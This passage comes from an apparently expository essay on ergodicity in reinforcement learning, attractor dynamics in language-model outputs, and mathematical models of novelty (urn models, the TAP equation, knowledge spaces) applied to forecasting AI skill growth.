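The safe route earns $80n$ points over $n$ trips. The direct route's expected total is still slightly higher after 22 trips, at 1,767 points to 1,760, but the safe route leads by 1,840 to 1,839 after 23. Its lead keeps growing because the direct route's expected total can never exceed 8,910. An agent that maximises its expected total over 23 or more trips will therefore choose the safe route. The average per trip is misleading because it applies only to a robot that is still intact when the trip begins.

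The answer also depends on how we count time. The direct route takes half as long, so a robot that sets off again immediately makes two direct trips for every safe one. Measured this way, the safe route is ahead only after about 1,900 time steps. Discounting, the common practice of giving later rewards less weight, can reverse the choice. If each trip counts for less than about 92% of the one before, the direct route has the higher expected total however many trips the robot makes. Baumann and colleagues leave open how discounting and ergodicity are connected in reinforcement learning.

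In the coin-toss gamble, staking everything gives the highest expected wealth after any number of rounds. A longer horizon therefore does not remove the conflict between the expected total and what happens in a typical run, which makes the gamble the stronger example of it.

### When rewards are ergodic

Baumann and colleagues prove that rewards are ergodic in the strict sense under several conditions. The agent's policy and the environment's probabilities must stay fixed, and there must be finitely many states. Each reward must depend only on the latest action and change of state. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other without falling into a rigid cycle, and its starting state must come from the long-run distribution. If only the starting-state condition fails, the two averages still agree eventually.

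An agent that is still choosing its policy needs a further guarantee, because some policies might confine it to one part of the environment. The classical approach requires every fixed policy to lead to a single connected set of states. Baumann and colleagues argue that a weaker condition is enough, namely that there is one best policy and the agent can get from any state to the region where that policy operates.

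Traps, disconnected environments and several other features of an environment violate these conditions. In the coin-toss gamble, each reward depends on earlier rewards, because they determine how much the agent can stake. Many biological and chemical processes grow by multiplication in the same way. Some quantities also never reach a stable distribution. A robot that tries to cover as much distance as possible should never reach a stable distribution of distances, whereas a controller that regulates the water in a tank can keep it near one level indefinitely.

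The environment's probabilities may also change, or appear to change. If several agents learn at once, each one's environment shifts as the others change their behaviour, so the same policy can earn different rewards at different times even if the rules of the game are fixed.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If every action always earned the same reward, the averages would agree in any environment, even one with traps. Finding one of these features is therefore a reason to compare individual runs, but it doesn't show that the runs differ.

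### Training for a single run

Changing the scale on which an agent measures success can make it optimise its own long-run performance. In the coin-toss gamble, the logarithm of wealth changes by one of the same two amounts in every round, however rich the agent is. These changes are ergodic even though wealth is not, so maximising their expected value also maximises growth along a single run. The logarithm is an *ergodicity transformation*, which turns a non-ergodic quantity into one with ergodic changes.

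If the agent doesn't know the rules, it must estimate the transformation from data. Baumann and colleagues' algorithm records how the size of the rewards varies with the total accumulated so far, then searches for a scale on which the fluctuations are about equally large at every total. PPO learned to win the coin-toss gamble when it trained on changes in the transformed total. The method also improved results on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a simulated arm to a target. But it needs a record of a run before it can estimate anything, and it doesn't account for the possibility that the right scale varies with the agent's state and actions.

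Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, add a measure of long-run growth to the usual objective. The agent maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[\text{total discounted reward}]+\lambda\,G,$$

where $G$ is the growth rate along a single run and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much it counts. For wealth that grows by multiplication, one can estimate $G$ from the geometric mean of the growth factors. Rewards in other tasks may be negative, which makes ratios and roots awkward. Sheng and Baumann therefore add up the rewards over a window of $N$ steps and take the $N$th root of the size of the sum, keeping its sign.

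With $\lambda=1$, this method also learned to win the gamble, and it did better than a standard algorithm at balancing the pole and landing a simulated spacecraft. However, its estimate is only loosely a growth rate, because measuring every reward in cents instead of dollars would change the estimate but not the true growth. The method also works only with a limited set of actions, and the user has to choose both $\lambda$ and $N$.

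Another approach keeps the rewards unchanged but makes the agent face the same choice many times within an episode, carrying its wealth from one choice to the next. Suppose a safe option leaves wealth unchanged and a risky one multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.6. An agent that maximises expected wealth takes the risk until the chance of loss reaches 56%, while one that maximises growth stops at 44%. Baumann and colleagues report that repeated choices move an agent's switching point from 56% towards 44%. This probably works partly because a finite sample of long episodes rarely includes the huge wins that raise the expected value.

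Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, address a related problem for agents that learn indefinitely. A risk measure is a number that expresses how bad a set of possible outcomes is, such as the average of the worst 5%. Rojas and Lee require that an agent with finite memory be able to calculate its risk, and that new observations never permanently stop affecting its assessment of that risk. A measure for one fixed date fails the second requirement because later observations cannot affect it, and postponing the date forever would require infinite memory.

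Rojas and Lee also reject measures that build up risk recursively from one step to the next, because they say such measures stop an agent from changing its mind. This argument is weaker, because the consistency condition, as usually understood, rules out preferring A to B today if B will look better tomorrow *whatever happens*, but still allows the agent to change its preference in response to particular news. Rojas and Lee's alternative, a class they call ergodic risk measures, meets both of their requirements. They illustrate it numerically with agents that earn an average reward over an unlimited time.

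### Would a utility function do the same work?

An economist might object that none of this requires ergodicity. Suppose an agent values wealth by its logarithm, so that every doubling is worth the same to it. If it maximises expected utility, it will stake a quarter of its wealth, because its expected gain in utility per round is exactly $g(\alpha)$. Gamblers call this rule the Kelly criterion. On this view, maximising an expected value is sensible as long as we average the logarithm of wealth rather than wealth itself.

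Baumann and colleagues accept much of this. They point out that work on risk-sensitive reinforcement learning already uses similar transformations, and that the two approaches are equivalent for certain kinds of reward. But they dispute the justification. They derive the transformation from how rewards accumulate, whereas others have often chosen it by intuition.

Maximizing long-run growth and maximizing logarithmic utility can lead to different choices when rewards add rather than multiply. Suppose heads won a fixed 50 points, tails lost a fixed 40, and the agent could go into debt. The gains would already be ergodic, so an agent that cares about long-run growth should accept every bet, while an agent with logarithmic utility would refuse when it was nearly broke. Which agent is right depends on what the points are for, not on ergodicity. The best choice also depends on who owns the agents.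 If each bet instead wins 50% or loses 40% of the stake, someone with a million agents who pools their wealth and shares it out equally after each round can stake everything and expect steady growth close to 5% per round.

Giving the agent a fuller description of the state helps less than giving it a utility function. If the state includes current wealth, each reward depends only on the state and the coin, which removes one of the violations that Baumann and colleagues list. But the distribution of wealth still never settles, and staking everything still gives the highest expected wealth from any starting point, so the agent makes the same choice.

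A forecaster can avoid most of this dispute by reporting both the expected wealth of 13,150 and the median wealth of 0.52, or the whole distribution. Both figures are correct, but it is a mistake to use the expected value to predict what one run will probably do.

### What one run reveals

Sometimes the average over runs is uninformative at the start, but watching a run soon gives a much better forecast. Pólya's urn, where drawing a colour makes it more likely next time, is a simple case. Before the first draw, the long-run share of red is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After $r$ reds in $n$ draws, Bayes' rule gives a forecast for that share with mean and standard deviation

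$$m=\frac{r+1}{n+2},\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n+3}}.$$

| Draws seen | Forecast of the long-run share | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 7 reds in 10 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 70 reds in 100 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Records from a million other urns add nothing to this table if the forecaster knows the urn's rule, but they matter a great deal if the rule is unknown. If they showed that every urn drifts back to half red, as Friedman's urn does, seven reds in ten draws would be no reason to expect an unusual long-run share. The forecaster can use other runs to estimate how much runs differ in the end, and the current run to estimate where in that range it is heading.

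This holds well beyond urns. Call a process stationary if shifting the clock doesn't change its probabilities. The urn's draws qualify, because before we have seen any of them, the thousandth draw has the same chance of being red as the first, and the same is true of any pattern of draws. The *ergodic decomposition theorem* states that every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones:

$$P(A)=\int P_\theta(A)\,d\mu(\theta).$$

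Here $P(A)$ is the probability of an event $A$, each $P_\theta$ is an ergodic process, and $\mu$ gives the weights of the mixture. Each run behaves as if a single ergodic process, drawn at random at the start, generated all of it. For the urn, each $P_\theta$ is a coin with a fixed bias, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For the two sealed rooms, the mixture has only two component processes.

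The time average of a run converges to the average for its own component, while the ensemble average combines all the components. More runs give a better estimate of each component's weight in that average, but they can't be used to predict which component the next run will follow. That component becomes easier to identify as the run's record gets longer, though the record gives little information about the others.

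This is hard to use with real learners for two reasons. First, a learner that keeps improving isn't stationary, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, though it may apply to some transformed quantity, like changes in the logarithm of wealth. Second, the differences between components may not be visible early. For example, the models that had learned different strategies for unfamiliar arithmetic had nearly equal scores until reinforcement learning made the scores diverge.

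### Many agents that settle in different places

*Self-Organization to the Edge of Ergodicity Breaking in a Complex Adaptive System* (Lesmana, Feng and colleagues, 2026) simulates 256 agents, each of which repeatedly chooses between two actions. Every pair of agents has a random, fixed connection that rewards them either for matching or for differing. These rewards conflict, so no combination of actions can earn all of them.

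The agents use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how good each action is. A setting called the temperature controls how often they try the action that seems worse. At low temperatures, the agents stop exploring and settle into one of many fixed points, a result that Lesmana and colleagues take from earlier work. The number of fixed points grows exponentially with the number of agents. At each fixed point, the learning rules keep the agents' choices stable, even though the group could do better by changing many choices together. These fixed points are states of the agents' actions and estimates, so different fixed points need not involve different skills.

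Lesmana and colleagues also measure whether separate runs agree, which Baumann and colleagues mention as an unsolved problem for reinforcement learning in general. They run the same system several times, wait for it to settle and record the distribution of the group's reward in each run. Their coefficient is the median distance between these distributions, which is close to 0 if the runs agree and close to 1 if the distributions don't overlap.

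This test would be useful for other learners, but the coefficient can mislead in both directions. Two runs can freeze into different sets of actions and still earn the same rewards, and the coefficient would then be 0. If each run settles on its own nearly constant reward, the coefficient will be close to 1 even if the rewards differ only slightly between runs. A forecaster would also want to know how large the differences are.

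In a further experiment, the system adjusted its own exploration. At each step, a beginner with a random temperature replaced the worst-performing agent. Over a broad range of memory lengths, the population settled near the boundary between runs that agree and runs that don't. With one of these memory lengths, it earned more than agents with any single fixed temperature. This advantage disappeared when the replacements stopped but the mix of temperatures stayed the same, so the continual disruption itself seems to have helped. However, populations that started deeply frozen stayed trapped.

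### Are language models non-ergodic?

In *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models*, Marín (2025) claims to prove that language models are non-ergodic, and combines this with an equation from the biologist Stuart Kauffman. Marín starts from the fact that a model's next word depends on the words before it. The same word can be followed by different text in different contexts, and reordering a passage can change what comes next. Marín concludes that language models have a lasting memory of their path, and that this violates ergodicity.

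To test for path dependence, Marín gave three small models, each with 1.3 to 1.5 billion weights, 30 school mathematics questions from MMLU, first with the answer choices in their original order and then shuffled. The number of steps in the models' solutions changed by 0.29 to 0.45 on average, and the average length of a step changed by about 12 to 16 units. A measure of how directly they reached an answer changed by only about 0.02.

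Shuffling the choices may well have affected the models, but this comparison can't show how much. Marín's models sampled words partly at random, so two attempts at the same question would also have differed. We can attribute the changes to the order only if they are larger than that variation.

Marín also reports sudden transitions in ability across three levels of difficulty, each with 90 questions. But the levels were based on the questions' positions in the dataset, which may not reflect their difficulty. Two of the three models never scored above 20%, although guessing among four choices would give 25%. Some of the reported correlations between constraints on the models have the significance values expected from only three data points. Together, these results are very weak evidence for any transition.

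Even with perfect experiments, the inference would fail. Marín expresses context dependence as

$$P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)\neq P(s_{t+1}\mid s'_t),$$

meaning that the next state depends on the present one. That is true of nearly every process with any memory. In the two rooms with a rarely used door between them, the learner's next room depends almost entirely on its present one, yet it eventually spends half its time in each. Non-ergodicity requires the influence of the start to last forever, and context dependence alone doesn't show that it does.

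### A finite chain with a very long memory

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, reach the opposite conclusion about the mathematics. A language model generating text with fixed weights is a Markov chain with finitely many states. The model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, from a finite vocabulary, and it can take only a limited number of them into account, its *context window*. If we define the state as all the text in the window, there are finitely many possible states, and the next state depends only on the present one.

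Suppose the window holds $K$ tokens. While it is filling up, each new token makes the text longer, so the chain never returns to an earlier state. Once the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest. A model normally gives every token some probability, however small, so it can replace the whole window with any other text in $K$ steps. There are therefore no traps among full windows, and the chain has a single long-run distribution that doesn't depend on the prompt. Zekri and colleagues also prove that after $n$ steps, the probability of being in any particular state differs from its long-run value by at most

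$$(1-2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K\rfloor-1},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in $K$ steps.

This bound has no practical use for a model of realistic size. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a context window of 2,048 tokens, which allows about $10^{9,628}$ possible full windows. Their probabilities add up to one, so the smallest is at most $10^{-9,628}$. The bound stays above one half until the model has generated more than $10^{9,630}$ tokens.

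The prompt might stop influencing the output much sooner than that. If the model sampled every token uniformly at random, regardless of context, the bound would be just as large, but the prompt would have no influence after 2,048 tokens. The calculation therefore shows only that the theorem alone can't justify ignoring the prompt in any text short enough for a person to read, not how long the prompt's influence lasts in a real model.

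Zekri and colleagues directly measured how quickly a toy model with two tokens and a window of three approached its long-run distribution. At temperature 1, where the model samples from its unaltered probabilities, this took about 300 steps. Raising the temperature to 2 made its choices more random and cut the time to 30 steps. At 0.2, the model had still not reached that distribution after a million steps. A forecaster with a shorter record at low temperature could easily have mistaken the model for a non-ergodic one.

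The theorem also depends on how people use models. Many systems exclude unlikely tokens, or always choose the most likely one, which gives some tokens a probability of exactly zero. The model can then enter a loop it cannot leave, and different prompts may lead to different loops. An agent that stores notes in a file has state outside its context window, so the chain would have to include the file as well.

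Marín's claim and the theorem by Zekri and colleagues both concern a model with fixed weights whose states are pieces of text, so neither shows whether *training* is ergodic. Two training runs could produce models with different skills, and each model could still generate text ergodically.

### Attractors in repeated generation

Experiments can show what happens over the shorter times that matter in practice. Several researchers feed a model's output back to it and look for an *attractor*, a set of states that the process tends to move towards and stay near. Unlike with a trap, the process may still be able to leave an attractor.

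In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The models tended to alternate between two wordings instead of drifting through the many possible ones. On a scale where 1 means identical, each version's similarity to the one from two rounds earlier averaged 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.60 for Llama3-70B.

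The alternation persisted when the researchers switched at random between four instructions or alternated between four models. It also appeared in tasks such as translating a text back and forth. But they generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable, which would tend to favour familiar wordings. A system that picked one candidate at random might wander more.

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, finds that the instruction determines whether a model's outputs settle into a stable cluster, or attractor. The outputs settled when the model repeatedly paraphrased a text, but kept moving when the same model repeatedly negated the text. A forecast based only on which model is running would miss this difference.

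Tacheny saw no alternation between clusters, which seems to conflict with the two-step cycles that Wang and colleagues report. This is probably because Tacheny compared meanings, while Wang and colleagues counted changes in the letters. A process that alternates between two wordings with the same meaning would stay in one cluster by Tacheny's measure but show a two-step cycle by Wang and colleagues' measure. Whether a process appears to have settled can therefore depend on what the observer records.

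In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), pairs of models debated 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. The researchers converted each reply into 384 numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for the topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, conversations started in a common region and moved towards areas characteristic of that model. This also happened when the speakers had no assigned side, and selected debates repeated with three random seeds ended in similar areas.

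One of the paper's measures of separation is less convincing. It takes the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model, then divides that by the spread of the model's own replies. Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as evidence that the models are separate, and the eight models scored from 1.50 to 4.08. But the distance always includes the spread within each model's replies, so the score can't fall below 1. Two models with identical groups of replies would score 2, and four of the eight scored less than that. The repeated seeds are better evidence, though there were only three.

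Ko and Geiping also describe Anthropic's 2025 report that copies of Claude Opus 4 often drifted into what it called a "spiritual bliss" state. In at least 90% of conversations between copies, they moved from philosophy to expressions of gratitude and then to symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerates the tendencies it finds in the other's replies. This feedback resembles the reinforcement in Pólya's urn, but nearly all the conversations end in the same state, perhaps because every copy starts with the same bias. An average over many such conversations would therefore predict the next one well.

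That average would be less useful if the partner changed. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, each tended to move towards the other's usual region, but by unequal amounts. Claude Haiku pulled other models strongly towards its own style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. An average over even a thousand conversations between copies of GPT-4.1 nano could therefore poorly predict how it would behave with Claude Haiku.

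## Can the rate at which new skills appear be forecast?

A forecaster who cannot predict which skills a learner will gain next might still predict how many. Two mathematical models of novelty could help. Both were designed for new things in general, such as words, songs and tools, and both assume that each new thing brings others within reach. In the first model, novelties usually become rarer as activity accumulates, while in the second they stay rare for a long time and then multiply explosively.

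### An urn that gains new colours

Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, extended Pólya's urn so that it can gain new colours. Their urn starts with $N_0$ balls, each of a different colour. At each step:

1. Draw a ball at random, record its colour, and return it with $\rho$ more balls of that colour.
2. If nobody has drawn this colour before, also add $\nu+1$ balls, each of a colour the urn has never contained.

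The first rule reinforces what has already happened, and the second, called triggering, adds new possibilities. For a learner, a draw might stand for one attempt and a colour for a skill, although a single success doesn't yet amount to a skill.

Let $D$ be the number of distinct colours drawn after $t$ draws. Each first draw uses up one unseen colour and adds $\nu+1$ others, so the urn holds $N_0+\nu D$ balls of unseen colours. It holds $N_0+(\nu+1)D+\rho t$ balls altogether. The chance that the next draw is new is the ratio of the two, which gives

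$$\frac{dD}{dt}=\frac{N_0+\nu D}{N_0+(\nu+1)D+\rho t}.$$

If $\nu$ is smaller than $\rho$, $D$ eventually becomes much smaller than $t$, and the right-hand side is close to $\nu D/(\rho t)$. The solution is then a power law, $D\propto t^{\nu/\rho}$. Power-law growth with an exponent below 1 is called *Heaps' law*, a name from research on how a text's vocabulary grows with its length. If $\nu$ is larger than $\rho$, the number of colours grows in proportion to the number of draws, with slope $(\nu-\rho)/(\nu+1)$.

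With $\nu/\rho=0.5$, a hundred times as many draws bring about ten times as many colours, because $100^{0.5}=10$. But this holds only in the long run. For a slightly altered version of the urn, Santoro, Petri and Tria (2025), in *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties*, give the whole curve:

$$D(t)=\frac{N_0}{\nu}\left[\left(1+\frac{\rho t}{N_0}\right)^{\nu/\rho}-1\right].$$

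Suppose $N_0=2{,}000$, $\rho=2$ and $\nu=1$:

| Draws | Distinct colours | Growth since previous row | Chance that the next draw is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 828 | 83 times | 71% |
| 100,000 | 18,100 | 22 times | 10% |
| 10,000,000 | 198,010 | 11 times | 1% |

Over the first 1,000 draws, the number of novelties grows almost in proportion to the number of draws, so a forecast based only on those draws would greatly overestimate how many novelties were still to come.

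The model also measures time in draws, so a forecast for a given date requires a separate forecast of activity. If a developer doubles a learner's total number of attempts every month and the exponent is 0.5, the number of skills grows by about 41% each month. That is exponential growth in calendar time, even though each new skill takes more attempts than the last.

In separate runs of the urn, $D$ grows with the same exponent but reaches different totals. Tria, Crimaldi and colleagues (2020) show in *Taylor's law in innovation processes* that when $\nu$ is below $\rho$, the ratio $D/t^{\nu/\rho}$ converges in every run to a value that varies randomly between runs. For the altered urn with $N_0=2$, $\rho=2$ and $\nu=1$, their formulas give a standard deviation of $D$ that stays at about 42% of its mean however long the runs last. With 200 starting colours instead of two, it is about 5%. A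 forecaster can therefore learn the exponent from other runs, but needs the run's own record to predict its total.

### Records of human activity

Tria, Loreto and colleagues compared the urn with four large collections of data. The books came from Project Gutenberg, an online library, and contained about 280 million words. Last.fm is a music service, and Delicious was a site where people saved web pages and labelled them with tags. The last column below is calculated from the fitted exponents:

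| What counts as new | Exponent | Increase in novelties from 100 times as many events |
|---|---|---|
| A word in English books | 0.45 | 8 times |
| An artist on Last.fm | 0.56 | 13 times |
| A song on Last.fm | 0.68 | 23 times |
| A page edited on Wikipedia | 0.77 | 35 times |
| A tag on Delicious | 0.78 | 36 times |

These exponents describe complete records, so they don't show how well someone could have forecast the second half of a record from the first. They also describe groups rather than individuals. For the individual Wikipedia editors the researchers examined, the number of different pages edited grew roughly in proportion to the number of edits, an exponent of about 1. Applying the group's exponent of 0.77 to one of these editors would have wrongly predicted a slowdown in new pages.

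The researchers also tested whether related novelties come close together, as they should if one leads to another. On Last.fm, for example, they treated songs by the same artist as related. Suppose an artist appears $k$ times in the record. The test divides the record, from the artist's first appearance onwards, into $k$ equal stretches and counts the appearances $f_i$ in each. It then calculates a normalised entropy,

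$$S=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{f_i}{k}\log\frac{f_i}{k},$$

which is 1 if every stretch contains one appearance and 0 if a single stretch contains them all. Four appearances divided as 2, 1, 1 and 0 give 0.75.

In the Last.fm and Wikipedia data, entropy was lower than in randomly reshuffled versions of the same records, so related events clustered. This also held for individual listeners, editors and books. The basic urn cannot reproduce this clustering because it has no groups of related colours, so Tria and colleagues built a second version in which colours unrelated to the last draw are less likely to come up. That version matched both the clustering and the growth curves.

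Clustering does not establish that one skill enabled another, however. The researchers note that entropy for some listeners dips at around ten songs, probably because people play whole albums. The first song on an album does not make the second possible. A learner's skills could cluster in the same way if its training data presented related tasks together, even if none was a prerequisite for another.

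### Why a good fit doesn't show path dependence

*Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion* (Tria, Loreto and Servedio, 2018) describes a version of the urn in which a colour drawn for the first time gets $\rho-(\nu+1)$ extra balls instead of $\rho$. Every draw then adds exactly $\rho$ balls, whether or not the colour is new. This makes the urn *exchangeable*, meaning that the probability of a sequence depends on how often each colour appears in it and not on the order. The exponent of the growth law is still $\nu/\rho$.

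This urn is not path-dependent by Page's stricter definition, which requires that order can matter. De Finetti's theorem applies to it, as it does to Pólya's urn, so its draws have the same statistics as independent draws from an endless list of colours whose frequencies were set at random beforehand. In that second process, every colour is available from the start, though some are very rare, and drawing a new colour never makes another available. A learner could therefore produce the same curve by finding ever rarer skills that had been within its reach all along.

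Tria, Loreto and Servedio conjecture that an expanding set of possibilities is needed to explain the data. They show that an urn with a fixed number of colours produces a new colour at nearly every draw at first and then runs out of new ones. This rules out a small fixed set of possibilities but not an infinite one. They also note that sampling from one fixed set of frequencies gives too little variation between texts. But their exchangeable urn produces about as much variation as real texts show, and it is equivalent to giving each run its own fixed set of frequencies. The amount of variation therefore can't settle whether an expanding set is needed either.

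Other models produce similar curves through different mechanisms. The review *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (Loreto, Servedio and colleagues, 2017) describes one in which the probability of a novelty is set to fall over time at whatever rate gives the desired exponent. Aletti and Crimaldi (2021), in *Damping effect in innovation processes*, changed the reinforcement instead. In their model of Twitter posts, a post's pull grows in proportion to its past popularity up to a threshold, and beyond that only with the square root of its popularity. The number of distinct posts then grows linearly, as it did in their data, so steady growth can come from weaker reinforcement as well as from strong triggering.

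A better test is to fit the model to one feature of the data and check whether it predicts another. Santoro and colleagues fitted the exchangeable urn to the growth curves of seven datasets, then used the fitted model to predict the gaps between successive novelties. The predictions were accurate for four datasets, covering users and content on Twitter and on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Last.fm had slightly more long gaps than predicted. For Wikipedia articles and books, the model failed to predict many long gaps, although it had fitted their growth curves.

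Santoro and colleagues suspected that this was because each collection joins many separate texts. They fitted an urn to each Wikipedia page, generated a sequence from each urn and joined the sequences. The combined sequence reproduced the long gaps. A single urn could also match Wikipedia's gaps, but its exponent was 0.22, whereas the growth curve had given 0.62. A forecaster with data from many learners would face the same problem, because a model that describes the combined record may not describe any individual learner.

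### New items from combinations of old ones

The second model comes from Kauffman's theory of the adjacent possible, often shortened to TAP, which is also the source of the equation in Marín's paper on language models. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, begin with the equation

$$\Delta M=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i\binom{M}{i}.$$

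Here $M$ is the number of items that exist at one step, $\Delta M$ is the change in that number by the next step, and the bracket is the number of possible groups of $i$ items. The number $\alpha_i$ is the share of those groups that produce something new at each step. Steel and colleagues have human tools in mind. There were perhaps a dozen kinds of stone tool 2.6 million years ago, several hundred kinds of tool by the end of the last ice age, and billions today.

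Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study a version in which a fraction $\mu$ of items disappears at each step and at least two items must combine. If groups of every size succeed equally often, it becomes

$$\Delta M=\alpha\left(2^{M}-M-1\right)-\mu M.$$

Suppose that there are ten items at first, that nothing disappears, and that one combination in 10,000 succeeds at each step:

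| Step | Items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 11.6 |
| 15 | 14.6 |
| 17 | 30.5 |
| 18 | about 152,000 |
| 19 | a number with over 45,000 digits |

The long plateau and the explosion have the same cause. Each new item can replace an old one in any existing combination, so it roughly doubles the number of combinations. Each wait for a new item is therefore about half as long as the one before, and all the waits add up to a finite time.

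Making large combinations harder only postpones the explosion. Cortês and colleagues divided the success rate by a constant for each extra item in a combination. Starting from two items, the explosion came after 18 steps when the constant was 10, after 144 when it was 100, and after 1,392 when it was 1,000.

Extinction, which for a learner would mean forgetting, has a sharper effect. In the run above, the ten items produce 0.1013 new ones at the first step, so the number of items shrinks from the start if more than 1.013% of them disappear per step. Below that rate, the number still explodes. For a random version of the model with a constant extinction rate, Steel and colleagues prove that the number of items always either explodes or falls to zero, so the model is a poor description of a learner that levels off and keeps the skills it has.

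A limit on resources changes the outcome much more. The equation assumes that the learner's capacity to try combinations grows as fast as the number of combinations. Between steps 17 and 18, the learner would have to try about 1.5 billion combinations. If it could try only a million per step, it would reach that limit at about 20 items and could then gain at most 100 new ones per step, so growth would be steady instead of explosive. Cortês and colleagues mention a version with limited inventors but leave it for future work. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) cites research in which ageing prevents an explosion in some cases.

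### Can anyone date the explosion in advance?

If the parameters are known, chance alone adds little uncertainty to the date of the explosion. Steel and colleagues work through a random version that starts with ten items, where each group of $i$ items produces something new at a rate of $0.01^i$. The average time to the explosion is about 242 units, with a standard deviation of 12. By their formula, it takes about 195 units to reach 100 items, and less than one unit remains once there are 500.

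But the parameters are hard to learn from the plateau, because few new items appear there. Suppose only pairs of items can combine, with a success rate chosen so that ten items still produce 0.1013 new ones at the first step. After ten steps, this version has 11.1 items and the earlier one has 11.6. Real items come in whole numbers and arrive partly by chance, so nobody could tell the two versions apart from a ten-step record. At step 19, the pairs-only version has about 12 items, while the earlier version's item count has over 45,000 digits. The pairs-only version takes more than 90 steps to explode.

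Small errors in the estimated rate of loss can also change the forecast. Cortês and colleagues start one model with two items and a success rate of 1%, for which the critical extinction rate is 0.5% per step. With no extinction, the explosion comes after about 85 steps. It takes 167 steps at an extinction rate of 0.4% and 327 at 0.49%, and it never happens at 1%.

The predicted date also depends on how someone counts items. In the continuous form of the equation in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, the time to the explosion is proportional to $2^{-M_0}$, where $M_0$ is the starting number of items. If the success rate stays the same, each extra item at the start halves the wait, and ten extra items cut it by a factor of about 1,000. Observers might agree to some extent on what counts as one stone tool, but one may count "adding" as a single skill while another counts adding one-digit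 numbers, carrying and adding fractions separately.

Steady growth can also turn explosive without warning. In one version of their model, Cortês and colleagues let single items give rise to variants at a rate of 1% per step and make combinations very rare. The number of items grows almost exactly exponentially until about step 210, when there are about 17 items and combinations begin to dominate growth. They conclude that predicting the timing is essentially impossible until the explosive growth has begun. This is true for a forecaster who has only the growth curve, but one who could separately measure how often combinations of each size succeed would be in a much better position.

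### Counting the skills of artificial learners

Neither model predicts which novelties will appear. The urn's colours are interchangeable labels, and the TAP equation treats every item alike. Tria, Loreto and Servedio give the example of a child learning to talk, whose first word is easy to guess and whose hundredth is much harder. A correct forecast that the child will learn 100 words would not make the hundredth easier to guess. It would also give a trivial skill the same weight as one that many others depend on.

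Tests of the urn model on human records are only indirect evidence about artificial learners, and the available counts for artificial systems mostly measure something other than skill acquisition. *Heaps' Law in GPT-Neo Large Language Model Emulated Corpora* (2023) finds that text from GPT-Neo, a family of openly available language models, also follows Heaps' law. The models' vocabulary grew unusually fast because many words appeared only once, an effect that was weaker in larger models. The words came from models that had finished training, so the count does not measure how fast a model gains skills. It does show that one-off events can inflate a count of novelties, so a researcher counting skills would need to require repeated success before recording a new one.

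Developers have strong reasons to catalogue language-model failures. Even so, *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) reports that as of May 2026 nobody had published a curve showing how the number of known kinds of failure grows as researchers examine more examples. The evidence was consistent with several growth laws, including Heaps' law and much slower, logarithmic growth.

An agent's final skill count is not enough to determine which growth law it followed. CODE-SHARP, which stores each skill with its prerequisites, accumulated about 90 skills per run in two billion steps of Craftax. If its skill count followed a power law with exponent 0.5, ten times as many steps would bring the total to about 285. Linear growth would bring it to 900, and an agent that had nearly run out of skills would stay close to 90. To distinguish these cases, a researcher would need the count at many points in each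 run, and enough runs to see how much the counts vary between runs.

The task can also determine the shape of the curve. A count of Crafter's 22 achievements must level off at 22 or below, as with the urn that has a fixed number of colours, even if the agent could go on learning elsewhere. Letting the agent propose its own skills avoids this ceiling, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of skills in agents built on language models, finds that fully autonomous discovery is rare and that most systems rely on prepared curricula, demonstrations or explicit rewards. A curve from such a system would partly measure how quickly its designers, or the language model that suggests its goals, supplied new things to learn.

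## Can a learner's next skill be predicted from its present ones?

To predict which skill a learner will gain next, and not just how many, we need to know how skills depend on one another or how that learner is progressing. Researchers have tried mapping prerequisites, tracking a learner's recent progress, fine-tuning weaker models to find abilities that are about to appear, and rerunning a learner's history from a saved point.

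### Maps of prerequisites

*Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (Doignon and Falmagne, 2015) summarises *knowledge space theory*, which Doignon and Falmagne introduced in 1985 for assessing students. The theory describes a student by the exact set of skills they have instead of by a score. A state is a repertoire that some student could realistically have, and the map is the collection of all such states. A student is ready to learn any skill that, when added on its own to their current state, produces another state on the map. The set of these skills is called the *outer fringe*, and it lists the student's adjacent possible.

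Take five skills: adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and finding an average. Suppose that subtracting and multiplying both require adding. A student can learn to divide either by repeated subtraction or by reversing multiplication, so dividing requires at least one of those two. Finding an average requires adding and dividing. The five skills have 32 combinations, but only 11 satisfy these rules:

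| Present skills | Ready to learn |
|---|---|
| None | Adding |
| Adding | Subtracting, multiplying |
| Adding, subtracting | Multiplying, dividing |
| Adding, multiplying | Subtracting, dividing |
| Adding, subtracting, multiplying | Dividing |
| Adding, subtracting, dividing | Multiplying, averages |
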